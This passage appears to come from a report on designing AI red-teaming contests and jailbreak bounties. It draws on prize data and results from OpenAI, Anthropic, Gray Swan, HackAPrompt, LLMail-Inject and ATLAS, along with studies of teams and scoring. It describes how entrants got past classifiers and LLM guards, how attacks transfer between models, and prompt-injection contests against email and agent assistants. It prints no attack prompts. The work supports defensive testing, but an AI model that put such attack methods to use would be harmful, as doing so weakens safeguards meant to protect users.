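OpenAI does not appear to have published how many people took part in any round or whether anyone won. Entrants can't provide this information either, because the non-disclosure agreement covers prompts, replies, findings and communications. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI doubled the reward because too few people were trying, because the safeguards had become harder to beat, or for some other reason.

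If the safeguards improved, the larger reward may not have made a discovery any more likely. In the worked example, halving each searcher's chance from 2% to 1% raises the minimum prize from $20,000 to $40,000. A $50,000 reward then gives a 37% probability of discovery, the same as $25,000 gave before. In both cases, an unclaimed reward would be weak evidence of safety, since searchers would miss an existing weakness 63% of the time.

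Giving attackers more information may be a cheaper way to make discovery more likely. If it raised each searcher's chance from 2% to 4%, a $25,000 prize would produce the same 89% probability of discovery as a $50,000 prize does at 2%. The average payout would be about $22,300 instead of $44,600.

Testing of GPT-5.6 suggests that this kind of help can matter. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) could see the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and the verdicts of its classifiers. OpenAI reports that the institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity tasks in every round of testing, often within hours. But the institute's testers are also unusually skilled, and OpenAI describes no comparison without the extra access. Real attackers would not have this information, so these results don't show how long they would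 need. The results may also not apply to biology, which has its own safeguards.

### Should only a universal jailbreak count?

*Constitutional Classifiers* described an Anthropic programme that offered rewards of up to $15,000 and whose goal was a single universal jailbreak. In February 2025, the programmer Simon Willison wrote that he was disappointed by this goal. He thought a method that worked on only some of the ten forbidden questions would also have shown worrying gaps in the protection.

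OpenAI has since given reasons for worrying less about narrow jailbreaks, though not in reply to Willison. It argues that a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with a model, so an attacker who needs a new jailbreak for each exchange would face rapidly growing effort and worse results. For biology, OpenAI hypothesizes that an attacker would need repeated help with problems specific to their own work, and that frequent refusals or account bans would slow them down.

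The arithmetic supports part of this argument. If an attacker needs 50 answers in a row and has a 95% chance of getting each one, the chance of getting all 50 is about 8%. An attacker who can keep trying will eventually succeed, so the argument depends on how well refusals and bans deter repeated attempts. It also doesn't apply where a single answer would be dangerous on its own.

Even if universal jailbreaks are the greatest danger and deserve larger prizes, less general ones are still worth paying for. A method that works on nine questions out of ten could be one small change away from working on all of them, and the developer never learns about it if entrants have no reason to report it. OpenAI itself used a less strict standard for the private companies that tested GPT-5.6. Their attacks had to work on several examples, and OpenAI then ran longer tests on the promising ones.

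The chance of winning an all-or-nothing prize also depends on the number of questions. If a method has an 80% chance of working on each question, independently, it will clear five questions 33% of the time but ten questions only 11% of the time. OpenAI's change from ten questions to five could therefore have made its bounty considerably easier. A method that works on one question is probably more likely to work on the others, which would make the difference smaller.

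#### Paying for partial success

OpenAI may give smaller awards for partial wins, but entrants can't count on them because they are at the company's discretion. A published scale for partial awards would help entrants plan.

Suppose each searcher in the earlier example also has a 10% chance of a partial success, and the organiser pays everyone who achieves one $2,000. This adds $200 to each searcher's expected earnings, half of the $400 cost. The smallest top prize that will attract anyone falls from $20,000 to $10,000. With a top prize of $25,000, about 112 people will search and the probability of a full discovery is 89%.

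This has the same effect as doubling the top prize to $50,000, for the same average total payout of about $44,600, but the organiser also receives about 11 partial results. Some of these may show where a universal jailbreak could come from, though several may be the same discovery, and judging them takes time.

Prizes should rise steeply with the number of questions a method answers. If an organiser with ten questions paid $5,000 for each one answered, an entrant whose method worked on eight would have $40,000 and might well stop, with only $10,000 more to gain. Paying $2,000 for five questions, $10,000 for eight and $50,000 for all ten would give her a stronger reason to continue. The organiser should also count only questions that the same method answers, or people will submit a collection of narrow tricks.

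### Where the $171,800 went

Gray Swan combined several prize schemes in the 2025 agent contest. It paid 161 people, about 8% of the field, and gave $53,712 to the top ten by total breaks. The prize tables on its leaderboard show which kinds of prize those ten won.

| Kind of prize | Total | Share won by the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Final ranking, top 100 | $42,500 | 24% |
| Weekly rankings in the first three waves | $41,000 | 40% |
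| First to break a whole wave on one model | $25,800 | 69% |
| Over-refusals, top 20 | $10,000 | 10% |
| Everything else | $52,500 | 16% |
| All prizes | $171,800 | 31% |

"Everything else" is what remains after subtracting the prizes listed in the public tables. It includes payments per break and prizes for first-timers, but Gray Swan has not published these amounts separately.

The top ten winners supplied 14% of the breaks but earned 31% of the money, mostly because of the speed prizes and weekly rankings. The other 151 winners averaged about $780.

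#### Rank prizes with a flat middle

The final ranking paid $2,000 for first place and $1,000 for fifth, but everyone from 6th to 50th received $500. The entrant in 6th place had 910 breaks and the one in 50th had 476, so the entrant in 50th could have found 400 more without earning a larger prize from this ranking. The entrant in 51st place, with 472 breaks, received $250 and would have doubled that by finding five more.

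A flat scale like this gives many people a realistic chance of winning something, which helps collect a large number of examples. It does little to keep a strong attacker working once their place is safe. But Gray Swan also offered the top ten fast-tracked job interviews with the company and UK AISI. For someone looking for a career in the field, finishing 10th instead of 11th could be worth far more than the $500 prize for either place.

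#### About a dollar a break

Each of the top ten received between $775 and $962 from "everything else", or about $1 per break on average. If these were all payments per break, entrants earned only about 3 cents per attempt, since they needed about 29 attempts per break on average. People presumably took part mainly for the larger prizes, for their reputation or because they enjoyed it.

That may have been lucky for Gray Swan. In the *Crowdsearch* model, a large crowd is sure to find the weakness only if some people would search without being paid. An organiser with a fun contest can discover much more on the same budget than one with tedious targets.

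A fixed prize pool limits what the organiser can spend, but entrants don't know in advance what a break will earn. With a fixed price per break, entrants know what they will earn, but the organiser's total spending is not capped. A fixed price also needs a limit on repeats, because otherwise entrants can earn the most by repeating one successful attack on the easiest model.

Entrants in Gray Swan's contest spent a lot of time on the hardest models, so the models came under unequal pressure. Entrants held 118,905 chats with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the most robust models, and 57,382 with Llama 3.1 405B, one of the least robust. The ranking gave no points for repeats, which probably contributed to this difference, although hard models also take more attempts because most attempts fail.

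#### The same $300 for easy and hard models

The speed prize was $300 for every model. In the second wave, someone won the prize for Mistral's Pixtral Large in less than an hour, while the prize for Claude 3.7 Sonnet took almost 24 hours. A fast attacker could therefore earn the most per hour by attacking the weakest models first, where the organiser had the least to learn.

The organiser could instead start every prize at $100 and raise it by $100 each day until someone wins. Models that are easy to break would then cost the organiser little, and the prizes for hard ones would grow until they were worth someone's time. An entrant who has already succeeded might wait for a larger prize, but a rival could win it first. Entrants could still agree to wait, so the organiser should set a maximum.

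The 2025 contest used all of these schemes at the same time, and nobody ran the same contest with different prizes, so we can't tell from it which scheme worked best. An organiser running several similar waves could find out by changing one prize between waves, ideally in random order.

### Newcomers and regulars

Gray Swan also gave prizes to first-timers who scored a break. Such a prize can make learning how a contest works worthwhile for people with little hope of placing in the top 100. It suits organisers who want different methods or who plan to run more contests. The published results don't show whether the prize attracted the first-timers or how many stayed.

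It makes sense to pay people for a first break instead of for signing up, because money that doesn't depend on results, as in the example of the guaranteed $20, takes away part of the reason to try. The target should also be hard enough that a newcomer has to learn something. Organisers can stop regulars from claiming the prize through new accounts by verifying winners' identities before paying.

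OpenAI recently added a five-tier loyalty scheme to its bounty for conventional security flaws, with larger bonuses at higher tiers (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). Maillart and colleagues, who studied 35 bug bounty programmes, instead recommended recruiting new people, because each researcher's discoveries in one programme slow down. Loyalty bonuses are easier to justify when the product keeps changing, since experienced researchers then have new things to find. OpenAI also plans short campaigns with separate bonus pools for newly launched features.

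OpenAI's basic payments depend on severity. Critical flaws in its main products can earn up to $30,000 and exceptional ones up to $100,000, before bonuses. A good report earns more than a poor one about the same flaw. According to Pogorelec, OpenAI says that a reliable demonstration helps engineers isolate the flaw and see when an attacker could exploit it. A red-teaming contest could likewise pay extra for an attack that works repeatedly, which would reduce the role of luck.

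OpenAI applied the new rates to reports still waiting for a decision, and it promised to pay the difference on rewards from the previous 30 days. This is worth copying whenever an organiser raises its prizes, because otherwise someone who expects an increase has a reason to keep a serious weakness secret until the increase comes.

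## Teams and the sharing of findings

A prize for the best entrant encourages people to work alone and keep their methods secret. An organiser can change this by allowing teams or by publishing successful attacks during the contest. Attackers can then use each other's ideas, but fewer of them search independently.

### What two attackers cover between them

Suppose attackers A and B each find 40% of a model's weaknesses. If their findings are independent, the share that both miss is 60% of 60%, or 36%, so together they find 64%. They would find only 40% together if they found the same weaknesses, and 80% if their findings didn't overlap.

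A team helps the organiser only if it finds more weaknesses than its members would have found between them by working separately. Suppose A and B would each have found 40% of the weaknesses alone. If their separate entries would have covered 64% between them, a joint entry that covers 55% is a loss for the organiser. If they would both have found the same weaknesses, that joint entry is a gain of 15 percentage points.

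A weaker attacker, C, finds only 10% of the weaknesses. If C's finds are independent of A's, C adds 6 percentage points to A's 40%. If C finds only things that A missed, C adds 10 points, which is more than a second strong attacker who duplicates A's work would add. But if A spends so much time helping C that her own coverage falls to 34%, and C gets no better, the pair covers 41% with independent finds, about what A would have covered alone.

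Teams have an advantage when an attack needs several ideas. Suppose breaking a target takes two ideas, and each person has a 30% chance of thinking of each one. Someone working alone breaks the target 9% of the time, and at least one of two people working apart breaks it 17% of the time. A pair that pools its ideas succeeds 26% of the time, because only one member has to think of each idea. If the target takes a single idea, the chance is 51% whether the two work together or apart.

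Large teams must be much better than individuals to make up for the smaller number of independent searches. If each of 50 entrants has an independent 3% chance of finding a severe weakness, the chance that at least one of them finds it is 78%. Ten teams of five would each need a 14% chance to match that, nearly five times the chance of one person.

An organiser with logs from an earlier contest can estimate the overlap between two people by checking how many targets they both broke and whether they used the same methods. The five leaders of the 2025 agent contest all broke the same targets, but they may have used quite different methods.

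### Teams compared with separate workers

*An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task* compared teams with the same number of people working separately, which is the comparison an organiser needs. Groups of 1 to 32 people plotted reports from a disaster on a map, a task called crisis mapping. People in teams put in less effort than independent workers, partly because they chose easier and less productive parts of the task. But they collaborated more as teams grew, and the largest teams outperformed an equal number of independent workers. This result may not apply to red teaming, because a crisis map is one shared product, while red teamers can attack separate targets without coordinating.

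In *Teamwork in Contests*, Lemus and Marshall (2023) studied 149 contests on Kaggle, where entrants compete to make the most accurate predictions from a dataset. Teams made up 8% of entries but 29% of those in the top 50. Better contestants may be more likely to form teams, so Lemus and Marshall compared people's scores before and after they joined a team with the scores of similar contestants who stayed solo. Joining a team raised scores by 0.04 to 0.1 standard deviations, roughly the typical gap between a contest's winner and the contestant in 40th place. Teams that stayed active made no more submissions than their members had made before, so the gain came from better submissions.

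About 8.4% of teams never submitted anything after they formed. Lemus and Marshall estimate that forming a team costs contestants the equivalent of 52% of the prize on average, which would explain why so few do it. In their simulations, banning teams led to more submissions but lowered the best score.

The Kaggle evidence supports allowing teams when the organiser wants to find one severe weakness. It is weaker evidence about coverage, because a Kaggle contest rewards a single best answer. Kaggle teams can also improve their predictions by averaging those of two members, which has no equivalent for two failed attacks.

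### Random teams and chosen teams

Riedl and Woolley's *Teams vs. Crowds* (2017) examined what makes a team of strangers productive. *From Crowds to Collaborators* (Boudreau, Gaule and colleagues, 2014), an earlier account of the same experiment, reports that the researchers randomly assigned 260 TopCoder programmers to 52 teams of five. The teams had ten days to write software that chooses the contents of a medical kit for space missions. Twenty-four teams competed for cash prizes of $1,000, and the other 28 had no cash prize.

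Money raised the share of people who did any work from 39% to 54%, and average hours from 5.8 to 12.5. It had no significant effect on how many messages people sent each other. Each additional active teammate was associated with 41% higher odds that a person did any work. The average team still had fewer than three active members, so an organiser who counts a team of five as five attackers may be including at least two who do no work.

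Teams scored higher when their messages covered more varied topics and when members worked in bursts at the same time rather than steadily. Both patterns still predicted performance after the researchers adjusted for cash prizes and members' skill. The abstract of the published version, in the Network Science Institute's *New paper by NETSI professor Chris Riedl* (2016), reports the same two patterns. But the researchers did not assign how teams communicated, and teams may have had more to discuss because they were making progress. The experiment compared teams only with each other, so it can't show whether the 260 programmers would have done better alone.

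Members of teams competing for cash anonymously proposed how to divide the $1,000, and the researchers used the average of the proposals. The proposed shares closely matched the members' measured contributions. A red-teaming contest could use the same method to reduce the reward for joining a strong team and doing nothing.

#### Letting people choose

*Innovation Experiments* (Boudreau and Lakhani, 2015) describes a larger part of the same TopCoder event, with more than 1,000 programmers. The researchers matched programmers in pairs by skill and asked one member of each pair whether they would rather compete alone or in a team. Both then got the option that member chose.

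| Format | Average hours, people who chose it | Average hours, people who were not asked |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 14.9 | 6.6 |
| In a team | 11.6 | 9.0 |

People who chose to compete alone worked more than twice as long as their matched counterparts. The difference in teams was smaller but in the same direction. An organiser who bans teams or makes them compulsory could therefore lose a lot of effort from people who would have chosen the other format.

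People may also want to choose their teammates. Lemus and Marshall cite Blasco, Boudreau and colleagues (2013), who found that self-organised teams performed better than randomly formed ones. This appears to be the TopCoder experiment in which people wrote software to detect images and text in patent documents. Boudreau and Lakhani list that experiment with about 1,000 participants and $50,000 in prizes. Lykourentzou, Vinella and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Organizing Teams in Online Work Settings*, also found that self-organised teams produced better work and had more satisfied members.

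Whether self-selected teams do better than random ones may depend on how much collaboration the task needs. Fischer, Rilke and Yurtoglu, in *Two Field Experiments on Self-Selection, Collaboration Intensity, and Team Performance*, found that self-selected teams did significantly worse when a task needed little collaboration and tended to do better when it needed more. Working through a long list of separate targets needs little collaboration, while building one complicated attack on an agent may need a lot.

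#### Strong attackers with weaker ones

People who choose their own teammates tend to pick others of similar ability. Fischer and colleagues saw this in their experiments, and Lemus and Marshall saw it on Kaggle. Kaggle teams were also about 11 percentage points more likely to never submit anything when the gap between members' best scores was one standard deviation larger. A strong contestant may abandon a weak partner, or the weak partner may leave the work to the strong one.

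These figures are a reason not to force top attackers to work with beginners when the aim is to find a severe weakness. A contest that needs more trained attackers in later years might still support training, for example by paying experienced people to mentor newcomers on practice targets. Mentoring between contests takes no time away from the search.

Two strong attackers with similar backgrounds may find some of the same breaks, so similarity in skill is a poor guide to how much a pair will cover. An organiser who helps people find partners could show each person's past methods as well as their rank, so that someone good at attacking in a chat could look for someone good at hiding instructions in files.

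#### Working alone first

Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010), in *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, compared groups that worked together from the start with groups whose members first worked alone and then met. The groups that started alone produced more and better ideas, and were better at recognising the best ones. Ideas that built on other people's suggestions were no better than the rest, which suggests that a team may not easily turn partial ideas into a strong one.

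Kaggle's rules have a similar effect. Contestants must make at least one submission of their own before joining a team, and those who joined one had made an average of 16 by then. The gains that Lemus and Marshall measured therefore also came from people who had already searched alone.

A red-teaming organiser could require everyone to work alone for the first week and then allow teams of two or three. The solo week would keep early searches independent and produce individual results, which participants could use to choose partners and the organiser could use to estimate skill. Larger teams are harder to justify because on Kaggle they did not necessarily do better than teams of two or three, which made up about 80% of all teams.

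### Team contests against AI models

None of these experiments involved attacking an AI model. Writing software is like attacking a model in that people don't know in advance which approach will work and can test each attempt quickly. But software usually improves gradually, while an attack either breaks a target or fails. Someone who joins a software project also has to understand the existing code, whereas anyone can paste a successful attack into a chat window. In idea-generation tasks, people have to judge which ideas are good, while a contest's judges quickly tell a red teamer whether an attack worked.

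HackAPrompt, an early prompt-injection contest, allowed teams of up to four. Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues (2023) report in *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* that more than 2,800 people took part and produced over 600,000 prompts. Contestants attacked three language models, all long obsolete, in ten challenges. The top five teams won $500 to $5,000 in cash, plus sponsor credits.

Contestants solved nine of the ten challenges within the first few days, and nobody ever solved the tenth. Further searching could then hardly improve coverage, but the scoring rules gave more points for shorter prompts, so teams had a reason to keep refining attacks that already worked. Some built software to share prompts among members, test them in bulk and partly automate the shortening. Teams can divide this kind of work more easily than the search for a new idea.

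HackAPrompt can't show whether teams were better than individuals at finding attacks. People chose whether to join a team. The larger of the two published datasets, with about 560,000 prompts from the testing page, is also anonymous, so nobody can use it to compare how many attempts teams and individuals needed.

#### The ATLAS challenge

A later contest, the ATLAS challenge of 2025, had 86 teams attacking models that accept both images and text. *Pushing the Limits of Safety* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes two phases of about three weeks each. Teams first attacked two models whose inner workings they could inspect. The best 20 teams then received new forbidden requests and an additional model they could not inspect. The top three won $1,200, $800 and $500, and the organisers invited them to present their methods at a workshop after the results came out.

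The rankings changed a lot between phases. The team that won the second phase had tied for 14th in the first, while the first-phase winner fell to ninth. None of the first-phase top three finished in the second-phase top five. For the 18 teams in both tables, the rank correlation is about 0.5. If the organisers had admitted only ten teams to the second phase, they would have excluded the eventual winner.

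That team had changed how it built its attacks after a disappointing first phase, so part of the movement reflects learning. The result gives organisers a reason to admit a generous number of teams to a final round, as with individuals. It doesn't show whether teams do better than individuals, because ATLAS had no comparison group of people working alone. The success of the two-person team that won Anthropic's prize for a universal jailbreak doesn't show this either, since nobody knows what the two would have found separately.

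#### A test that an organiser could run

When contestants form their own teams, an organiser can't separate the effect of teamwork from differences between people who choose to team up and those who don't. To measure the effect of teamwork, the organiser could ask who is willing to work with a partner, then randomly choose half of these volunteers to work in pairs and have the rest work alone. Everyone would have the same targets and number of hours.

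A fair test of teamwork compares each pair with the pooled finds of two randomly selected solo volunteers. If pairs break 22 targets on average and two soloists together break 26, teamwork has reduced coverage, even if each soloist broke only 16. The organiser should also compare the number of distinct methods and the most severe break in each group, because teams could cover fewer targets and still be better at difficult attacks.

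### Sharing attacks during the contest

Publishing attacks as entrants find them makes all the entrants work a little like one large team. Boudreau and Lakhani tested this kind of sharing on TopCoder, using a genomics problem from Harvard Medical School with $6,000 in prizes. They divided 722 people who had signed up into three groups for two weeks. One group could see and reuse each other's solutions throughout, and another kept its solutions secret until the end. The third kept its solutions secret at first and began sharing them partway through, as a check on the results.

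Fewer people took part in the open group than in the secret one, and its members worked less, presumably because they expected rivals to copy anything good. Yet the open group performed better, both overall and on average, because its members concentrated on improving approaches that already worked well. They also experimented less and explored a narrower range of approaches.

Boudreau and Lakhani suggest that openness works best when a problem has one best solution that people can approach step by step, and that separate searches are better when there are many unrelated good solutions. By that reasoning, openness should help an organiser who wants to turn a jailbreak that answers eight of ten questions into one that answers all ten. It may hurt an organiser who wants to find as many weaknesses as possible, because the open group in the experiment searched more narrowly. But the experiment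 had only one large group under each main policy, so a few influential early solutions could have affected a whole group's results.

#### Announcing that someone has succeeded

An organiser can also reveal that somebody has succeeded without revealing how. *Contests for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2017) examines whether to announce successes and how to divide the prize. In its model, nobody knows whether success is possible, and entrants become more pessimistic as attempts fail. If the organiser announces successes at once, winner-take-all works best. But hiding successes and dividing the prize equally among everyone who succeeds can lead to more discovery.

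In a simplified example, ten people are looking for a weakness that has a 50% chance of existing. If it exists, each person has a 20% chance of finding it in a week of work. Each week of work costs a person $200 in time. The contest lasts two weeks and the prize is $10,000. Under a winner-take-all rule, people who find the weakness in the same week split the prize.

When successes are public and the winner takes the whole prize, everyone works in the first week. If nobody succeeds, they all learn that ten searches have failed, and the chance that the weakness exists falls from 50% to about 10%. A second week is then worth at most $194, even to someone with no remaining rivals, so everyone stops.

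If the organiser hides successes, an entrant who fails in the first week knows only about her own failure. She still believes there is a 44% chance the weakness exists. She will have to share the prize with anyone else who finds it, but a second week is worth about $244 to her even if everybody continues, so she carries on.

| Scheme | Value of a second week after failing | Chance of discovery if the weakness exists |
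|---|---|---|
| Public successes, winner-take-all | At most $194 | 89% |
| Hidden successes, winner-take-all | At most $119 | 89% |
| Hidden successes, equal shares | $244 | 99% |

Hiding successes isn't enough if the contest is winner-take-all. An entrant in the second week then earns nothing if someone secretly succeeded in the first, so she has even less reason to continue. Sharing the prize while announcing successes doesn't help either, because the news that no one has succeeded is just as discouraging.

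The best scheme depends on the number of entrants. With five entrants instead of ten, a failed first week is less discouraging, and a second week is worth up to $494 when successes are public and the winner takes the whole prize, compared with $441 when successes are hidden and the prize is shared equally. Secrecy is most useful when many people are attacking a target that may be unbreakable, because a leaderboard showing thousands of failures and no breaks could lead everyone to give up.

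#### The rule against sharing jailbreaks

Gray Swan forbids participants in its Arena to discuss or share jailbreaks for a challenge until it has awarded all the prizes, unless that challenge has different rules. It also runs a live leaderboard, so entrants can see how well their rivals are doing without seeing their methods. This differs from the hidden contest in the model, where entrants don't know whether anyone has succeeded.

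The rule makes sense for a contest in which copying an attack takes seconds. If one person published an attack that worked on 20 targets and 200 others pasted it in, the contest would gain 4,000 breaks but no new coverage. Those breaks would also make discoveries look less concentrated among a few attackers than they were. Comparisons between models would be less reliable too, because a model's attack success rate would depend partly on whether a published attack happened to work on it.

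When contestants can't see each other's methods, two people who each have half of an attack may never find each other. Allowing small teams reduces this problem without revealing methods to the whole field. An organiser can also publish attacks on a target after closing it, if those attacks don't work on targets that are still open. In a contest like the one in 2025, they often would work, because almost all the models stayed the same from week to week.

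After the experiment on openness, TopCoder introduced a format in which people first work independently and can then borrow each other's code. A red-teaming contest could likewise keep attacks secret in a first stage and pay for them before revealing any. In a second stage, the organiser would show selected attacks to entrants who had signed confidentiality agreements, and pay for improvements such as making a narrow jailbreak work on more questions. The original finder should receive part of any prize for an improvement, since otherwise people may hold back their best attacks until the second stage. The organiser should calculate attack success rates only from the first stage, when entrants are searching independently.

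## Paying for and estimating coverage

A contest can collect thousands of breaks that add little coverage. This can happen when entrants copy each other, when one person reuses a single method on many targets, or when entrants all concentrate on the easiest targets. An organiser who wants coverage has to reward something other than the number of breaks, and afterwards estimate how many weaknesses nobody found.

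### Many breaks on few targets

The indirect prompt injection contest had 13 models and 41 scenarios, so it had at most 533 targets, counting each model-scenario pair as one. Only the first break of each target adds coverage. Entrants made 8,648 breaks, so at least 93% of them hit a target that someone had already broken.

These repeats were concentrated in the weaker models. Entrants made about 1,670 breaks of Gemini 2.5 Pro, an average of 45 for each of its 37 behaviours. The roughly 60 breaks of Claude Opus 4.5 covered only 13 of the same 37. Dziemian and colleagues also report full coverage for DeepSeek V3.1, but that model can't process images, so entrants could attack it on only 29 behaviours. Publishing only the percentages would hide this difference. Entrants also made fewer attempts on Opus than on Gemini (12,000 compared with 19,600), which may be the only reason a few of its 24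 remaining behaviours went unbroken.

Coverage of a fixed list can also reach 100%, at which point it no longer separates strong models from weak ones. In the 2025 agent contest, entrants broke every model on every behaviour, although the models' attack success rates on Gray Swan's leaderboard range from about 1.5% to 6.5%. Target coverage also doesn't measure weaknesses outside the list.

Attack success rates can also mislead, because they depend on which targets people chose to attack. In the *LLMail-Inject* contest (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025), 839 people tried to make a simulated email assistant send an unauthorised message. Teams often refined an attack on one target and then reused it on others, so the first target collected most of the failures. Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore also report what share of the teams that tried a target eventually broke it, counting each team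 once however many successful attacks it sent. On the most complex of the four tasks, with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the assistant, 60% of teams got past a text classifier, 32% got past a language model acting as a guard, and 17% got past all the defences together. Teams still chose their targets, so those that tried the hardest ones may have been stronger than average.

### Attacks that work almost everywhere

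Dziemian and colleagues compared the wording of successful attacks to find their five families of near-identical ones. Some families worked on many more scenarios and models than others.

| Family | Attacks | Scenarios | Models | People who supplied it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 | 21 | 9 | 1 |
| 2 | 11 | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 18 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 19 | 3 | 9 | 9 |

Four people each found one of the four families that reached the most scenarios. Together, these families make up about 1% of the breaks. Nine people found the fifth family, perhaps because they all knew the same technique. It is the only one of the five that the contest would still have found if any one of its finders had not taken part.

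After the contest, Dziemian and colleagues tested how well attacks transferred between models. The 44 sampled attacks that had broken Opus worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Of the attacks that had broken Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, none worked on Opus and only 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 25% to 64% worked on weaker models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports the same pattern for the 2025 contest.

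Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack has to exploit a more fundamental weakness to beat a well-trained model. They also mention that entrants could develop an attack on a weak model and then adapt it to a strong one. This simpler cause may explain part of the pattern, since some attacks that reached Opus had probably already worked elsewhere. The 44 attacks may also come from only a few people.

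The organiser usually learns more from a break of the most robust model than from another break of the weakest, so it makes sense to pay more for it. The organiser can then run every successful attack against all the other models. This is cheap, and the organiser doesn't have to pay entrants for repeating the same attack on other models. Attacks on weak models are still worth collecting, since some exploit weaknesses that only those models have.

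### What counts as a different method?

Counting distinct methods measures coverage better than counting targets, but the count depends heavily on how a method is defined. Dziemian and colleagues had a language model describe the strategies in each submission, which gave more than 150,000 descriptions. They grouped these into nearly 1,000 clusters, then reduced the clusters to 27 strategies. The average attempt used about four of them. In the LLMail-Inject data, one clustering program sorted the 208,095 different prompts into 500 groups. Another found 198 groups and left 92,615 prompts ungrouped.

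An organiser can report almost any number of attack methods, depending on how finely they divide them. For a developer, it is useful to count two attacks as the same method if one fix would stop both. The organiser should set the definition before the contest, and two people should independently classify a sample of the attacks to see how often they agree.

### Seven ways to score the same three people

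Suppose a contest has five targets. The organiser opens targets 1, 2 and 3 in the first week, and they are easy enough that 20 people break each one. Targets 4 and 5 open in the second week. Four people break target 4, and only one breaks target 5.

Entrant D is the first to break the three easy targets, using one method on all of them and submitting 60 reworded versions of it. Entrant E breaks targets 1 to 4 with three methods. E breaks the easy ones late but is the first to break target 4. Entrant F ignores the easy targets and spends the whole second week on target 5.

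| Rule | D | E | F | How to game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every break counts | 60 | 4 | 1 | Reword one attack many times |
| One point per person and target | 3 | 4 | 1 | Use one method everywhere and skip hard targets |
| First finder only | 3 | 1 | 1 | Have scripts ready for the opening minute |
| Points fall as more people succeed | 0.12 | 0.61 | 0.85 | Use extra accounts to devalue rivals' targets |
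| New targets each week | 3, then 0 | 3, then 1 | 0, then 1 | Save a method for the next opening |
| Random assignment | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | Open extra accounts to draw easier targets |
| One point per distinct method | 1 | 3 | 1 | Disguise one method as several |

D beats F under each of the first three rules, even though only F found a weakness in target 5. The organiser would lose almost nothing without D, because 19 other people also broke every target D broke.

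Gray Swan's main rule in 2025 gave each person one point per target. This stops D from earning extra points by rewording an attack, but an easy target earns as many points as a hard one. Entrants can also give a working attack to a friend without losing points, and the friend earns full points too. Gray Swan's rule for its over-refusal prizes was stricter and required each person's entries to be "meaningfully distinct from each other, independent of models or behaviors". This is the last rule in the table, and it needs judges who can recognise a disguised repeat.

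First-finder prizes reward D for discoveries that someone else would have made soon. They work better on hard targets, where there may be no second finder. An organiser can wait until a few days after the contest opens, then offer first-finder prizes only for targets that are still unbroken.

#### Points that fall

The scores in the fourth row come from the formula LLMail-Inject used. A target starts at 1 point, and its value is multiplied by 0.85 each time a team breaks it. This reduction applies to everyone, including teams that have already broken the target. The first team receives the full value, each later team receives 5% less than the one before, and nobody receives less than 75%. Abdelnabi and colleagues explain that the 75% floor keeps latecomers from giving up on targets that many teams have already solved.

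Each of D's easy targets is worth 0.85^20, or about 0.04 points, while F's target is worth 0.85 because no one else broke it. The organiser doesn't need to know in advance which targets are hard, since the entrants' results set the values. In HackAPrompt, Schulhoff and colleagues instead fixed the weights beforehand. They gave double points for attacks on ChatGPT because it had been harder to attack in their own tests. Fixed weights let entrants know in advance what a break will earn, but an organiser who misjudges the difficulty will send people to the wrong targets.

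Falling points also give entrants a reason to delay reporting breaks. If F reports on Tuesday, the live leaderboard may show rivals that target 5 is breakable, and each rival who then breaks it reduces its value by 15%. The bonus for early teams partly offsets this. Friends can also raise their scores by dividing the targets among themselves, which the organiser may not mind because it widens coverage.

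#### New targets and blocked copies

Weekly targets help latecomers and show whether an early leader can do anything new. In the example, D leads in the first week and scores nothing in the second. But short waves are hard on people like F, who may need more than a week for one difficult target, so old targets should stay open for a smaller reward.

New targets alone don't stop people from reusing an old method. In its second phase, LLMail-Inject also blocked close copies of attacks that had succeeded in the first. The new attacks seem to have been different, since Microsoft's original text classifier caught 60% of the successful attacks from the first phase but only 43% from the second. The organisers strengthened several other defences at the same time, so the blocklist may not fully explain the change.

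#### Assigning targets at random

For the random-assignment row, the organiser assigns each person one easy target and one hard one at random. D is assigned targets 1 and 5 and breaks only target 1. E is assigned 2 and 4, F is assigned 3 and 5, and each breaks both of their targets. F turns out to be good at easy targets too, which was not visible under any of the other rules.

Assigning targets to participants guarantees that somebody tries every target, so an unbroken one is stronger evidence that the target is hard to break. It also takes time away from people who have their own ideas to pursue. Assigning only a few targets to each person, as an organiser might already do to measure skill, limits the time they lose.

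### What theory says about crowding

In *Intense Competition can Drive Selfish Explorers to Optimize Coverage*, Collet and Korman (2018) model how rewards affect crowding when identical searchers each choose one site without knowing where the others will go.

Suppose two entrants each have time to attack one of two targets and will break whichever they choose. Breaking one target is worth $1,000 to the organiser and breaking the other is worth $800, and the rewards match these values. If everyone who breaks a target receives its full reward, both entrants choose the $1,000 target and nobody finds the weakness in the other. If entrants who break the same target split its reward, each has a reason to try the $800 target sometimes. At equilibrium, neither can gain by changing how often they choose each target.

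| Reward when both break the same target | Chance that each chooses the $1,000 target | Average value of what they find |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward for both | 100% | $1,000 |
| Half each | 67% | $1,333 |
| Nothing for either | 56% | $1,356 |

Collet and Korman prove that paying a finder only when no one else finds the same thing always gives the best coverage that people can achieve without coordinating. Splitting the reward equally among finders never loses more than half of that coverage. Giving every finder the full reward, as a contest does when it awards one point per person per target, can be worse by a factor of roughly the number of entrants.

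Paying only sole finders would be harsh in practice, because a rival could cancel someone's reward by copying the attack. Splitting the reward achieves almost as much in the example and is easier to defend as fair. An organiser who sends the two entrants to different targets gets the full $1,800. Real entrants differ in skill, attack many targets and change their minds, so the theory supports making popular targets less rewarding but doesn't show exactly how much less.

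A sensible combination for coverage is a ranking with falling points, a few assigned targets, and a small fixed payment for each person's first break of a target. The fixed payment gives people a reason to report breaks that others have already found. The organiser needs those reports to estimate what everybody missed.

### Estimating what nobody found

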